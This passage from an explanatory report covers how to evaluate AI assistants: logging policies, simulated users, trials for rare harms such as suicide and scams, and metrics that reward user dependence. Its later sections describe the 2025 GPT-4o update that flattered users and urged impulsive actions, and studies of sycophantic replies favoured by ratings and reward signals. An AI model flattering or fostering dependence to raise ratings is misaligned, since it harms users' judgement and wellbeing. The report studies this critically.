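Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which logging policy, meaning the one that generates the data, makes inverse propensity weighting most accurate. If the developer knows nothing about the outcomes or about the policies to be evaluated, choosing every action equally often gives the best protection against a large error. If the developer knows both, the best probability of each action is proportional to

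new policy's probability × √(success rate)

For the budgeting assistant, the rule compares 0.8 × √0.30 with 0.2 × √0.20 and gives a prompting rate of 83%. The resulting estimate is less than 1% more precise than one from running the new policy. The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of label. If the developer counted completed purchases instead of postponed ones, the best rate would be 79%.

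The log's design matters much more when there are many options. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 possible recommendations and a new policy that used only the ten best. An estimate from 1,000 entries in a log focused on the ten most promising options was about as accurate as one from 100,000 entries in a log of random recommendations. The focused log worked because it covered nearly the same options as the new policy. It would have been useless for evaluating a policy that recommended other options.

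Random advice about debt could do lasting damage, unlike random music recommendations, which are at worst annoying. As in any trial, the assistant should randomise only among reasonable actions, which limits the policies that its log can be used to evaluate.

### Simulated people and simulated worlds

Simulation avoids the weights by generating the missing outcomes. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a model on logged sessions to predict what an agent will see after each action. A new agent then acts in this simulated environment, and the model predicts its rewards. The method ranked agents accurately on a range of tasks, although errors can build up from one step to the next. One example is an agent shopping on a website, where a given click leads to much the same page whoever makes it. A person's response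 to a prompt is harder to predict because it depends on facts the logs don't contain.

The main objection to simulating users is that the simulator relies on assumptions about the counterfactual it is meant to supply. If nobody in the log received a prompt after midnight, the simulated response to one is a guess based on other situations, and repeating the simulation doesn't test that guess. Ozolcer and Bae's simulator has a similar limitation. Rewarding the simulated coach for learning about the user in the first two turns raised the rate of achieved goals from 93.5% to 97%, but the researchers had built in the user types that the coach was learning to recognise.

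Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a language model playing a user from a short description fills in the rest of the person from the conversation. Given "a 30-year-old man", the model may play a serious athlete if a coach uses technical language, and someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. The two coaching styles are then tested on different people, as they would be if users had chosen their own coach.

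Suppose the savings prompts have no effect, and the simulator's description doesn't mention thrift. Without prompts, half the time the model plays a careful saver, who saves $180 a month, and half the time it plays someone who saves $40. With prompts, it plays a careful saver 70% of the time, because such people are more likely to have a savings goal. Average savings rise from $110 to $138, so the prompts appear to raise savings by $28 a month.

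Lin and colleagues tested whether simulated users stayed the same across conditions by asking them about things an assistant can't change, such as their race or citizenship. In one experiment, an assistant spoke either well or badly of a book, and the simulated users said whether they had heard of it before the conversation. For most of the models tested, these answers differed between conditions. Adding more background about each user often reduced the differences, particularly when it included answers to questions related to the task. But adding general facts such as income and education sometimes made the differences larger. The researchers recommend treating a simulated experiment as an observational study unless there is evidence that the simulated people stayed the same.

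Comparisons with real people also give reasons to be cautious about simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback. More capable models didn't necessarily simulate people more realistically. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents succeeded 31% of the time with Americans on tasks where they never succeeded with simulated users. On tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, they succeeded 39% of the time with real people.

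A simulator that matched such averages could still be wrong about a new policy. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) points out that simulated users can object to an assistant's replies as often as real people do overall, yet object just as often when the assistant behaves differently. In its tests on real conversations, whether the assistant had challenged the user made far less difference to the main simulator's responses than to real users' responses. Three other simulators came closer to real users. A developer comparing two policies needs a simulator that reproduces how people's responses change between them, and can check this only with data from real people under both policies.

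Simulation is more trustworthy for the assistant's side of the conversation, because the developer can run the actual model on stored requests, as Jin and Syrgkanis propose, and read its replies. This can reveal broken tools and plainly bad advice before any user encounters them.

### Learned policies in real trials

The best check on a policy learned from data is to assign people at random to that policy or a simpler one. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, did this in the DIAMANTE trial, which sent text messages about walking to people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. In one group, a bandit algorithm, which tries different options and shifts towards those that work best, chose the type and timing of each day's messages. A second group got messages at random, and a third got only a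 weekly question about mood. These are the model's estimates of daily steps over 24 weeks:

| Messages | At the start | Gain | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the algorithm | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 |
| Chosen at random | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question only | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 |

The statistically significant difference in gains is evidence for the learned policy. But the algorithm's group started lowest and finished only 46 steps a day ahead of the group with random messages, so regression to the mean may explain part of its gain. The statistical model also allowed for differences in people's starting levels but not in their trends, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The analysis included 168 people instead of the planned 276 and left out anyone with fewer than 28 days of step data.

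The trial also can't separate the effect of better choices from the effect of sending more messages. The algorithm skipped the motivational message on 9% of occasions, whereas random choice skipped it on 24%. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same number of messages.

A larger trial by an overlapping team had a less encouraging result. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, assigned 1,121 adults to 60 days of mental health tips chosen by an algorithm, tips chosen at random, or daily mood questions without tips. Depression scores fell by 3.1 points with the algorithm, 2.5 with random tips and 2.7 with mood questions alone, and the differences between groups were not significant. People with milder depression seemed to do better with the algorithm than with random tips, but the researchers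 looked for this only after seeing the main result.

The algorithm had little data to learn from. It used a separate model for each person and chose among seven options, including no tip, at three times of day, which left about three days of data for each of the 21 combinations. It also aimed to raise daily mood ratings, which may not be the best guide to depression two months later. The researchers suggest learning from all participants together, which would give the algorithm more data but make its advice less personal.

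Language models offer another way to personalise messages. Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, compared five methods of writing messages about physical activity. Over four weeks, 54 people, mostly young adults at a university, described their day and then received a message from a method drawn at random, with probability 0.20 for each. They rated the messages for helpfulness from 1 to 5:

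| Who chose the persuasion technique | Fixed wording | Written by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.62 | Not tested |
| Bandit | 2.76 | 3.79 |
| Language model | Not tested | 3.79 |
| Language model with the user's history | Not tested | 3.89 |

Letting a language model write the message added about a point, but using a bandit to choose the technique made no measurable difference. In interviews, people said they wanted the message to respond to what they had just written, which fixed wording couldn't do.

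Because the probabilities were known, researchers could use the same log to evaluate other rules for choosing among the five methods, such as a rule that depends on the user's mood. But they could only estimate how those rules would affect ratings. Hofer and colleagues didn't report whether the better-rated messages led anyone to exercise more.

No estimator can correct for a reward that measures the wrong thing. Ozolcer and Bae's coach earned a point whenever a tool worked properly, whether or not the user needed the tool. Likewise, an accurate estimate of how many purchases the new prompting policy would postpone doesn't show how much money users would save.

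## Rare and severe outcomes

Fraud losses, suicides and missed medical emergencies matter far more than late-night purchases, but an assistant's effect on them is much harder to measure because they happen to so few people. Enough data can overcome this problem, but few studies can collect it.

Suppose a serious loss strikes one user in 10,000 each year, and the developer hopes that a warning will cut the rate by 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group in a trial needs roughly this many people:

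7.85 × (p₀ + p₁) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the rate of losses without the warning (0.0001) and p₁ is the rate with it (0.00008), so each group needs about 3.5 million people. If the loss struck one user in 100, each group would need only about 35,000. In both cases, the two groups together would record about 640 losses. Precision for rare events depends almost entirely on the number of events rather than the number of people, so 640 is a useful target for any study designed to detect a 20% fall.

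Seven million people is less than 4% of the 200 million who bring money questions to ChatGPT, so a very large company could run this trial. The company would still have to find out which participants suffered a loss, and chat logs rarely contain that information.

### When nothing happens

A small study will often record no serious events, which is only weak evidence of safety. If n people each face a risk p, the probability that none of them has the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three: if nobody among n people has the event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A budgeting assistant with 1,000 users and no serious losses could therefore have a rate of 3 in 1,000, 30 times the rate in the example above. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 people without a serious loss.

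Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, studied 596 visits to neurology clinics by patients a statistical model had rated at high risk of a suicide attempt. The medical records showed no attempts or suicidal thoughts in the 30 days after any visit. By the rule of three, the true rate of either could still be as high as about 0.5%.

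The model's average predicted risk was above 3%, which would mean almost 20 attempts. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics or the records missed some events. Missing events are plausible, because it would be surprising if none of these patients had a suicidal thought in a month. The rule of three holds only if the records capture every event.

### False alarms and people "saved"

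An assistant that tries to warn only people in danger needs a way to detect them. Suppose the detector catches 80% of the people who would otherwise suffer the loss and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, the results are:

| | Would suffer the loss | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged users are in danger. If the assistant warns every flagged user and the warning has no effect, about 10,000 will still come to no harm. A developer who counted those 10,000 as saved would claim 100 times as many rescues as there were people in danger in the whole population, when the warning could have saved at most 80. This is the opposite of the mistake in the overdraft example, where successful warnings looked like false alarms.

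Each month, the US Veterans Health Administration's suicide-prevention programme, REACH VET, uses a model to identify the 0.1% of patients with the highest estimated risk. Staff then review their care and contact them. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) applied the model to records from 2018. The model flagged about 6,276 of 6.3 million patients a month, and an average of 3.4 of those flagged died by suicide in the next 30 days. If the programme counted every flagged patient who did not die by suicide as saved, it would claim to have saved over 6,200 lives a month, although only about 179 of all its patients died by suicide in that time.

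About 98% of that month's suicides were among patients whom the model did not flag, so even perfectly effective outreach would have prevented only about 2% of the deaths. The programme was already running in 2018 and may have prevented some deaths among flagged patients, but Harris and colleagues think this effect was small.

### A trial with silent alerts

A fair test runs the detector on everyone and hides the alert from a random half of the people it flags, so that flagged people are compared with other flagged people. With the detector in the table, such a trial would need about 44,000 flagged users in each group to detect a 20% fall in losses among them. The assistant would have to monitor almost 9 million people to find those 88,000 users, but researchers would have to follow up only the 88,000.

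*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) used this design in six American hospitals. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss because it causes no symptoms. The hospitals' software detected it in 6,030 patients. For a random half, doctors saw a pop-up about the injury when they opened the patient's record. For the others, the software logged an alert without showing it to anyone.

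Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, started dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. The alerts did change care slightly. For example, doctors recorded the injury for 70% of patients with alerts and 63% of those without. Overall death rates were the same, but the rates differed by type of hospital:

| | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
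|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | |

The death rate without alerts at the non-teaching hospitals matched their rate two years before the trial, so an unusually lucky control group doesn't seem to explain the excess deaths. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the risk of death was still 58% higher with alerts. But they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and the non-teaching hospitals had only 92 deaths. They also tested several possible mechanisms, including excess fluids and doctors' fatigue from too many alerts, and none explained the deaths. Wilson and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis, which seems right, but the finding is still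 a strong reason not to assume that alerts are harmless.

Later studies add little support for the alerts. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 2,208 patients that combined an alert with recommended treatment steps. Care changed, but patients' outcomes did not improve. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, though kidney injury worsened in fewer patients with alerts.

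### Recruiting people at high risk

The kidney trial had an advantage partly because its main outcome was common. Researchers who study a rarer outcome can get more events by recruiting people at high risk. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for such a trial in people who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. Four American health systems randomly assigned 18,882 of them to usual care or to an offer of one of two programmes, delivered mainly through online messages. One programme provided outreach from a care manager, and the other taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, including mindfulness and paced breathing.

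*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports that 540 people harmed themselves over 18 months, 45 of them fatally. Offering care management made no detectable difference to the risk of self-harm, but offering skills training raised it by 29% (97.5% confidence interval 2% to 64%). The increase was smaller under a broader definition of self-harm and slightly larger for severe cases, but neither result was statistically significant. The skills come from an established therapy, but the evidence of harm, though not overwhelming, is strong enough to advise against offering this programme.

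Without random assignment, the same programmes could have looked protective. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project*, a summary of the trial, reports that people who took part for less than three months had a higher risk than those who continued longer. But people who never responded to the invitation also had a lower risk than those who left early, so self-selection probably explains much of the difference.

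Even among people at such high risk, 45 deaths are far fewer than the roughly 640 needed to detect a 20% reduction. Results from a high-risk group also may not apply to everyone else, which matters when most deaths occur outside that group.

### Commoner events and combined outcomes

Another way to get more events is to study a related outcome that is more common. Simon and colleagues note that the United States had over 40,000 suicides a year and about 600,000 emergency department visits for suicide attempts. Counting visits instead of deaths provides about 15 times as many events, but it uses visits as a surrogate for deaths, with all the risks of any surrogate.

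*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) linked the REACH VET programme to a 5% reduction in the probability of a recorded suicide attempt. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) examined deaths by comparing flagged patients with those at slightly lower risk, before and after the programme began. Before it began, the flagged group's risk of suicide over 12 months was 1.34 times that of the other group. Afterwards it was 1.68 times as high, a 25% increase in the ratio.

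The confidence interval for that 25% runs from a 6% fall to a 67% rise, so the programme may have helped, done nothing or done harm. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference. They also suggest that the outreach might affect attempts and deaths differently, because people who die by suicide are more often older and male than people who survive an attempt, and it may work less well for the people who die.

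Combining attempts and deaths into one outcome gives the deaths very little influence on the result. In the data that Harris and colleagues analysed, about 325 flagged patients a month attempted or died by suicide, and only 3.4 of them died. If a programme cut non-fatal attempts by a fifth but doubled deaths, the combined outcome would still fall by 19%. Researchers who use a combined outcome should therefore always report deaths separately too.

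### Staggered roll-outs, self-controlled designs and pooling

A health service that has already decided to introduce an alert everywhere can still estimate its effect by randomly assigning hospitals different start dates. In any month, it can compare hospitals that have started with those still waiting, so it doesn't mistake a general improvement in care for an effect of the alert.

Wilson and colleagues cite two studies of kidney alerts that show how much study design can matter. A British study with a staggered, randomised roll-out covered 24,059 cases and found shorter hospital stays but no change in deaths. A before-and-after study of 64,512 patients found that deaths fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. The alerts may have caused that fall, since deaths among patients without kidney injury didn't change over the same period, but care for kidney injury could have been improving for other reasons.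 A staggered roll-out needs many hospitals, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, and the comparison ends once the last hospital starts using the alerts.

A self-controlled design uses only people who had the event and compares different periods in each person's life. Suppose the budgeting assistant sends every user a reminder about scams in one randomly chosen week out of every four. Over a year, 300 users lose money to a scam. If the reminders do nothing, about 75 of the losses should fall in weeks with a reminder. If only 60 do, the weekly rate is 25% lower in those weeks than in the others, which is borderline evidence that the reminders help. The developer needs data on only those 300 people, even if millions use the assistant.

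As in an N-of-1 trial, carryover is a problem. If a reminder protects users for months, the comparison misses most of the benefit.

Organisations can also pool their events. *Zero Suicide Model Makes a Dramatic Difference* describes a study of a suicide-prevention model in six American health systems with more than 300,000 patients. The study compared the combined rate of attempts and deaths before and after each system adopted the model, and found a reduction in attempts. AI companies could do something similar by sharing only the number of people and events in each trial group, and no conversations. They would first have to agree on what counts as an event. They would also have to publish each company's results separately, because a pooled average can hide a product that does harm, just as the overall death rate in the kidney trial hid the difference between hospitals.

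### Scam warnings

The figures banks publicise about scam warnings can have the same problem as the count of people "saved", even though scam warnings should be easier to evaluate than suicide prevention because banks can observe payments directly. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that, over two months, the Australian bank's customers abandoned $48.5 million of payments after it warned them of a possible scam.

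Some of those payments were surely scams, but the total doesn't show how many. Suppose a bank processes a million payments, of which 100 are scams, and the detector from the earlier table flags 80 of the scams and roughly 10,000 genuine payments. If the warnings lead customers to abandon half of the flagged scam payments and a tenth of the flagged genuine ones, they abandon 40 scam payments and 1,000 genuine ones. If all the payments are the same size, 96% of the abandoned money was never at risk. NAB's detector may be far better, but customers could also have abandoned some payments without a warning, or made them later by another route.

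A registered study, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, randomly assigns participants to a standard mobile payment process or to one of three versions with tips or warnings. An online experiment like this can show whether a warning changes people's choices at the moment of payment. To learn whether it prevents losses, a bank would have to randomise real warnings and track later payments and fraud reports. It could also check how many of the accounts customers tried to pay turned out to belong to fraudsters.

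### When to withhold a warning

A developer should never withhold a warning at random when the danger is clear, as with a transfer to a known fraudster. In less clear cases, people tend to notice the harm caused by silence but overlook the harm a warning can cause. In the skills-training trial, the people who received no offer were safer. At the non-teaching hospitals in the kidney trial, patients without alerts were less likely to die. The control group in any such trial should keep all its usual help.

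Asking for consent may reveal the information that the trial is supposed to withhold. Wilson and colleagues enrolled patients without consent because telling patients in the control group about their kidney injury would have worked much like an alert. An ethics board had also accepted that the alerts posed minimal risk, but the researchers later said this assumption had proved wrong for this alert.

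An independent board checked the results during the trial, but its analyses did not separate the hospitals, so it could have missed an excess of deaths at two of them. A developer should decide in advance which groups of users to check separately.

The developer can also randomise only users whose risk scores are close to the detector's cut-off, since nobody knows exactly where the cut-off should be. The result would show whether to move it.

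Another option is to give everyone some help and randomise its form, as Walsh and colleagues did in the neurology clinics. At a random half of visits, a pop-up told the clinician that the patient had a raised risk of suicide. At the other half, the same information was available behind a small icon. Clinicians decided to assess the risk at 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the icon. Because neither group had any recorded suicidal events, the trial couldn't show whether the extra assessments helped anyone. The decision to assess was also an imperfect measure, because clinicians in the pop-up group documented only about half of the assessments they said they would do.

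Two forms of help are also likely to differ less from each other than either does from no help. If the difference is 10% instead of 20%, and the event happens to one person in 10,000, the trial needs about 15 million people in each group.

### What AI companies measure

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that this is more than a million people a week.

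OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports tests of an update to GPT-5, the company's default model at the time. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards according to an automated grader, up from 77%. Clinicians who compared its replies with those of the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesirable ones. Across all the mental health topics tested, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in real conversations about self-harm.

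These figures all measure what the model wrote, as does the score on OpenAI's finance benchmark. A reply that recommends a crisis line gets the same score whether the person calls the line, closes the app or was never in danger.

Later announcements have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can alert a friend or relative the user chose, after a trained reviewer checks the conversation. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews within an hour, but the announcement has no data on whether the contacts get in touch or whether users are safer as a result.

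*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports what happened to people after alerts from Sona, a well-being chatbot that notifies human clinicians when a user reports suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire or a conversation. In the second phase, 172 of 650 participants triggered 284 alerts in about a month. Clinicians first tried to contact them after an average of about 12 minutes, but reached only 73. In 71 completed assessments, they found one person with current suicidal thoughts, who had not responded to several attempts at contact a month earlier.

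On a separate set of test conversations, Sona's detector caught all 58 that involved active suicidal thoughts. By the rule of three, it could still miss about 5% of such cases. It wrongly flagged 2 of 309 other conversations, or 0.6%. At that rate, if one conversation in 10,000 involved active suicidal thoughts, the detector would raise about 65 false alarms for every true one.

Of the 83 participants who reported suicidal thoughts at the start and answered again after 30 days, 45 no longer reported them. Since everyone had the chatbot and the alert system, nobody knows how many would have improved without them. Glasner and colleagues do not claim that the system reduced harm, and they call for research on its effects.

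OpenAI has enough users to do that research. If people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT harm themselves about as often as those in the skills-training trial (roughly 3% over 18 months), a trial would need about 24,000 of them to detect a 20% fall in that rate. That is fewer than one in 40 of those who raise the subject in a single week. Everyone could get the standard reply and crisis line details, and a random half could also get a new form of support, such as a message the next day. Finding out what happened to them would be harder. The skills-training trial used hospital records and state death records, and OpenAI would need its users' permission to do the same.

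## Success measures that reward dependence

Most developers can't see their users' hospital records or next year's bank balances, but they can see every day how users rate replies, how often they come back, how long they stay and how much advice they follow. Developers can use any of these four as a success measure, but each can rise either because the assistant is helping people or because people are becoming less able to manage without it.

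### Taking the assistant away

Reliance means using an assistant for something a person would otherwise do alone or with other help. Dependence is reliance that leaves the person less able or less willing to manage without the assistant. Telling them apart requires taking the assistant away and comparing how the person manages with how they would have managed if they had never had it.

Suppose there are three budgeting assistants, and their users would each have saved $110 a month if they had never had one:

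| What the assistant does | Savings while using it | Savings after losing it | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches users to budget | $130 | $130 | +$20 |
| Budgets for them | $130 | $110 | $0 |
| Budgets for them, and they lose the habit | $130 | $90 | −$20 |

All three assistants look equally good while people have them. Savings can fall after an assistant is removed even if it didn't create dependence. Users of the second assistant save $20 less once they lose it, but that only returns them to what they would have saved anyway. Only the third assistant leaves people worse off than if they had never used it.

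A person can keep a skill but stop using it, so a test that takes the assistant away should record whether people attempt the task, not just how well they do it. It should also run for more than a few days. Someone who has just lost an assistant may do badly for a week simply because they haven't gone back to the spreadsheet they used before.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, grades reliance on a scale from users who function normally without access to the AI to users who can't function without it. But the grades are based on what people type, and someone who tells Claude they can't get through the day without it may be exaggerating, or may have struggled just as much before. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Some of those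 people might be worse off if they had never found the assistant, so transcripts can show heavy reliance but not dependence.

### How each number can rise while the user does worse

Users rate a reply before they know how its advice will turn out. Suppose a user asks the budgeting assistant whether they can afford a $90 pair of shoes, and it answers that they deserve a treat. The user feels better and gives the reply a thumbs-up. Nine days later the rent payment fails, but the user never changes the rating. Advice to wait would have been better, but it might have received a lower rating.

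Return visits rise when a problem keeps coming back. If the assistant tells a user whether they can afford a pair of shoes but never explains how to work it out, the user has to ask again about a coat. Sessions also get longer when a conversation repeats itself. A worried user asks whether this month's budget is safe, feels relieved for a few minutes, and then asks again in different words. Sharma and colleagues describe heavily reliant users who consulted Claude over 40 to 300 or more exchanges, sometimes about whether to shower or eat first.

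The share of advice that users follow rises when they stop checking it. Suppose a user rejects one suggestion in three because it overlooks a bill the assistant doesn't know about. If the user stops checking, the share rises from 67% to 100%, and the increase is all bad advice. In the GPT-4o trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most people followed the advice, but it did not detectably improve their well-being.

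A measure with these flaws can still be a reasonable guide until the developer starts using it to choose changes. Suppose the developer makes one change at a time and always picks the one that adds the most visits. Helpful changes, such as better forecasts of bills, add four monthly visits per user at first, then two, then one, as the obvious improvements run out. Each of these added visits saves the user $2. Changes that play on worry, such as a vague alert about a problem, always add 1.5 visits and cost the user $3 a month.

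| Round | Change the developer picks | Extra visits so far | Extra savings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpful | 4 | $8 |
| 2 | Helpful | 6 | $12 |
| 3 | Worrying | 7.5 | $9 |
| 4 | Worrying | 9 | $6 |
| 5 | Worrying | 10.5 | $3 |
| 6 | Worrying | 12 | $0 |

After two rounds, visits and savings have risen together, and a developer who checked would conclude that visits are a good surrogate for savings. By the sixth round, visits have doubled again and the savings are gone. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the helpful changes run out before the worrying ones do. Choosing by visits would do less damage in a product with plenty of real improvements left to make.

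Training can produce the same result with less human review. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If the reward favours replies that bring people back, the model can learn to worry or flatter users without anyone proposing it.

### An assistant that teaches itself out of a job

A hypothetical user faces four tricky spending decisions a month. Each correct decision saves $10, and without help the user decides correctly half the time. One assistant answers every question correctly and explains nothing. A second assistant also answers correctly but teaches the user how to decide, so each month the user needs help with half as many decisions as the month before. After learning the method, the user gets 90% of the unaided decisions right. Both assistants shut down at the end of the year.

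| | Answers only | Teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in the first year | 48 | 8 |
| Savings in the first year | $480 | $440 |
| Savings in the second year, with no assistant | $240 | $432 |
| Savings over both years | $720 | $872 |

The teaching assistant leaves this user $152 better off but gets a sixth of the visits. Its developer would see activity halve every month and might well conclude that users were abandoning a bad product. Even a two-month trial would favour the other assistant, by eight visits to six.

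Teaching would matter less in this example if the answering assistant never shut down and cost nothing. Its user would then save $960 over the two years, more than the $872 that the teaching assistant's user saves. Dependence therefore does more harm when people are more likely to lose the assistant or must pay more to keep it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

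The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

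The trial couldn't independently check the training because both used the same kind of evidence. If training on ratings teaches a model to please people to their detriment, a trial that also counts ratings will show a success. It is still uncertain how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI describes no experiment that removed only the new signal, and it reports that users' stored memories also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

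OpenAI now says that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when trials with users look good. In its first statement, it also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback. That should help with advice that users regret within weeks, but it would do less about dependence, since a person can be satisfied for years with an assistant they can't do without.

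### Flattery and the wish to return

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effects of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone they knew and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that endorsed the user's actions or one that disapproved of them. The effects of the endorsing model, on seven-point scales, were:

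| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Wish to return with similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

A developer who sees only the last two rows would choose the endorsing model. People couldn't easily protect themselves. In another experiment, participants trusted a reply less when the researchers attributed it to an AI instead of a person, but the reply changed their judgement just as much.

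The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The gap in ratings may therefore partly reflect dislike of an AI that disapproved. In the live conversations, nobody established who had really been at fault, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been correct. The hypothetical experiments avoided this problem by using dilemmas in which members of an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, and their effects on judgement were larger.

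Cheng and colleagues asked people after a single conversation whether they would like to come back. Despite the paper's title, they didn't test for dependence in the sense used here, because they did not check whether anyone had become worse at handling a quarrel alone. The result is strong evidence that ratings and intended return visits can favour worse advice, but only suggestive evidence about the effects of months of such advice. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, comparing an agreeable AI with a neutral one, points in the same direction.

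### How users rate risky conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in ordinary use. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if it could lead a user to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that isn't their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

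To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers turned to a separate set of more than 500,000 that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down:

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

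The last two rows help explain the first. The signs that someone had acted against their values often included regret, as when someone sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". People who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it. Ratings seem to reflect harm once the user has noticed it, and can favour the assistant until then.

This comparison is weaker than an experiment because only some people leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who seek a verdict on a partner may also give thumbs-up ratings more readily. But the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so it doesn't arise simply because people give higher ratings to conversations about relationships.

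Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people will prefer and then supplies a reward signal for training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The share of disempowering replies it chose changed little as the number of options increased. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, which may be why it didn't show the bias in the raw ratings. So training on human preferences doesn't necessarily make the problem worse, but this preference model wouldn't have fixed it.

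### Contact that creates its own demand

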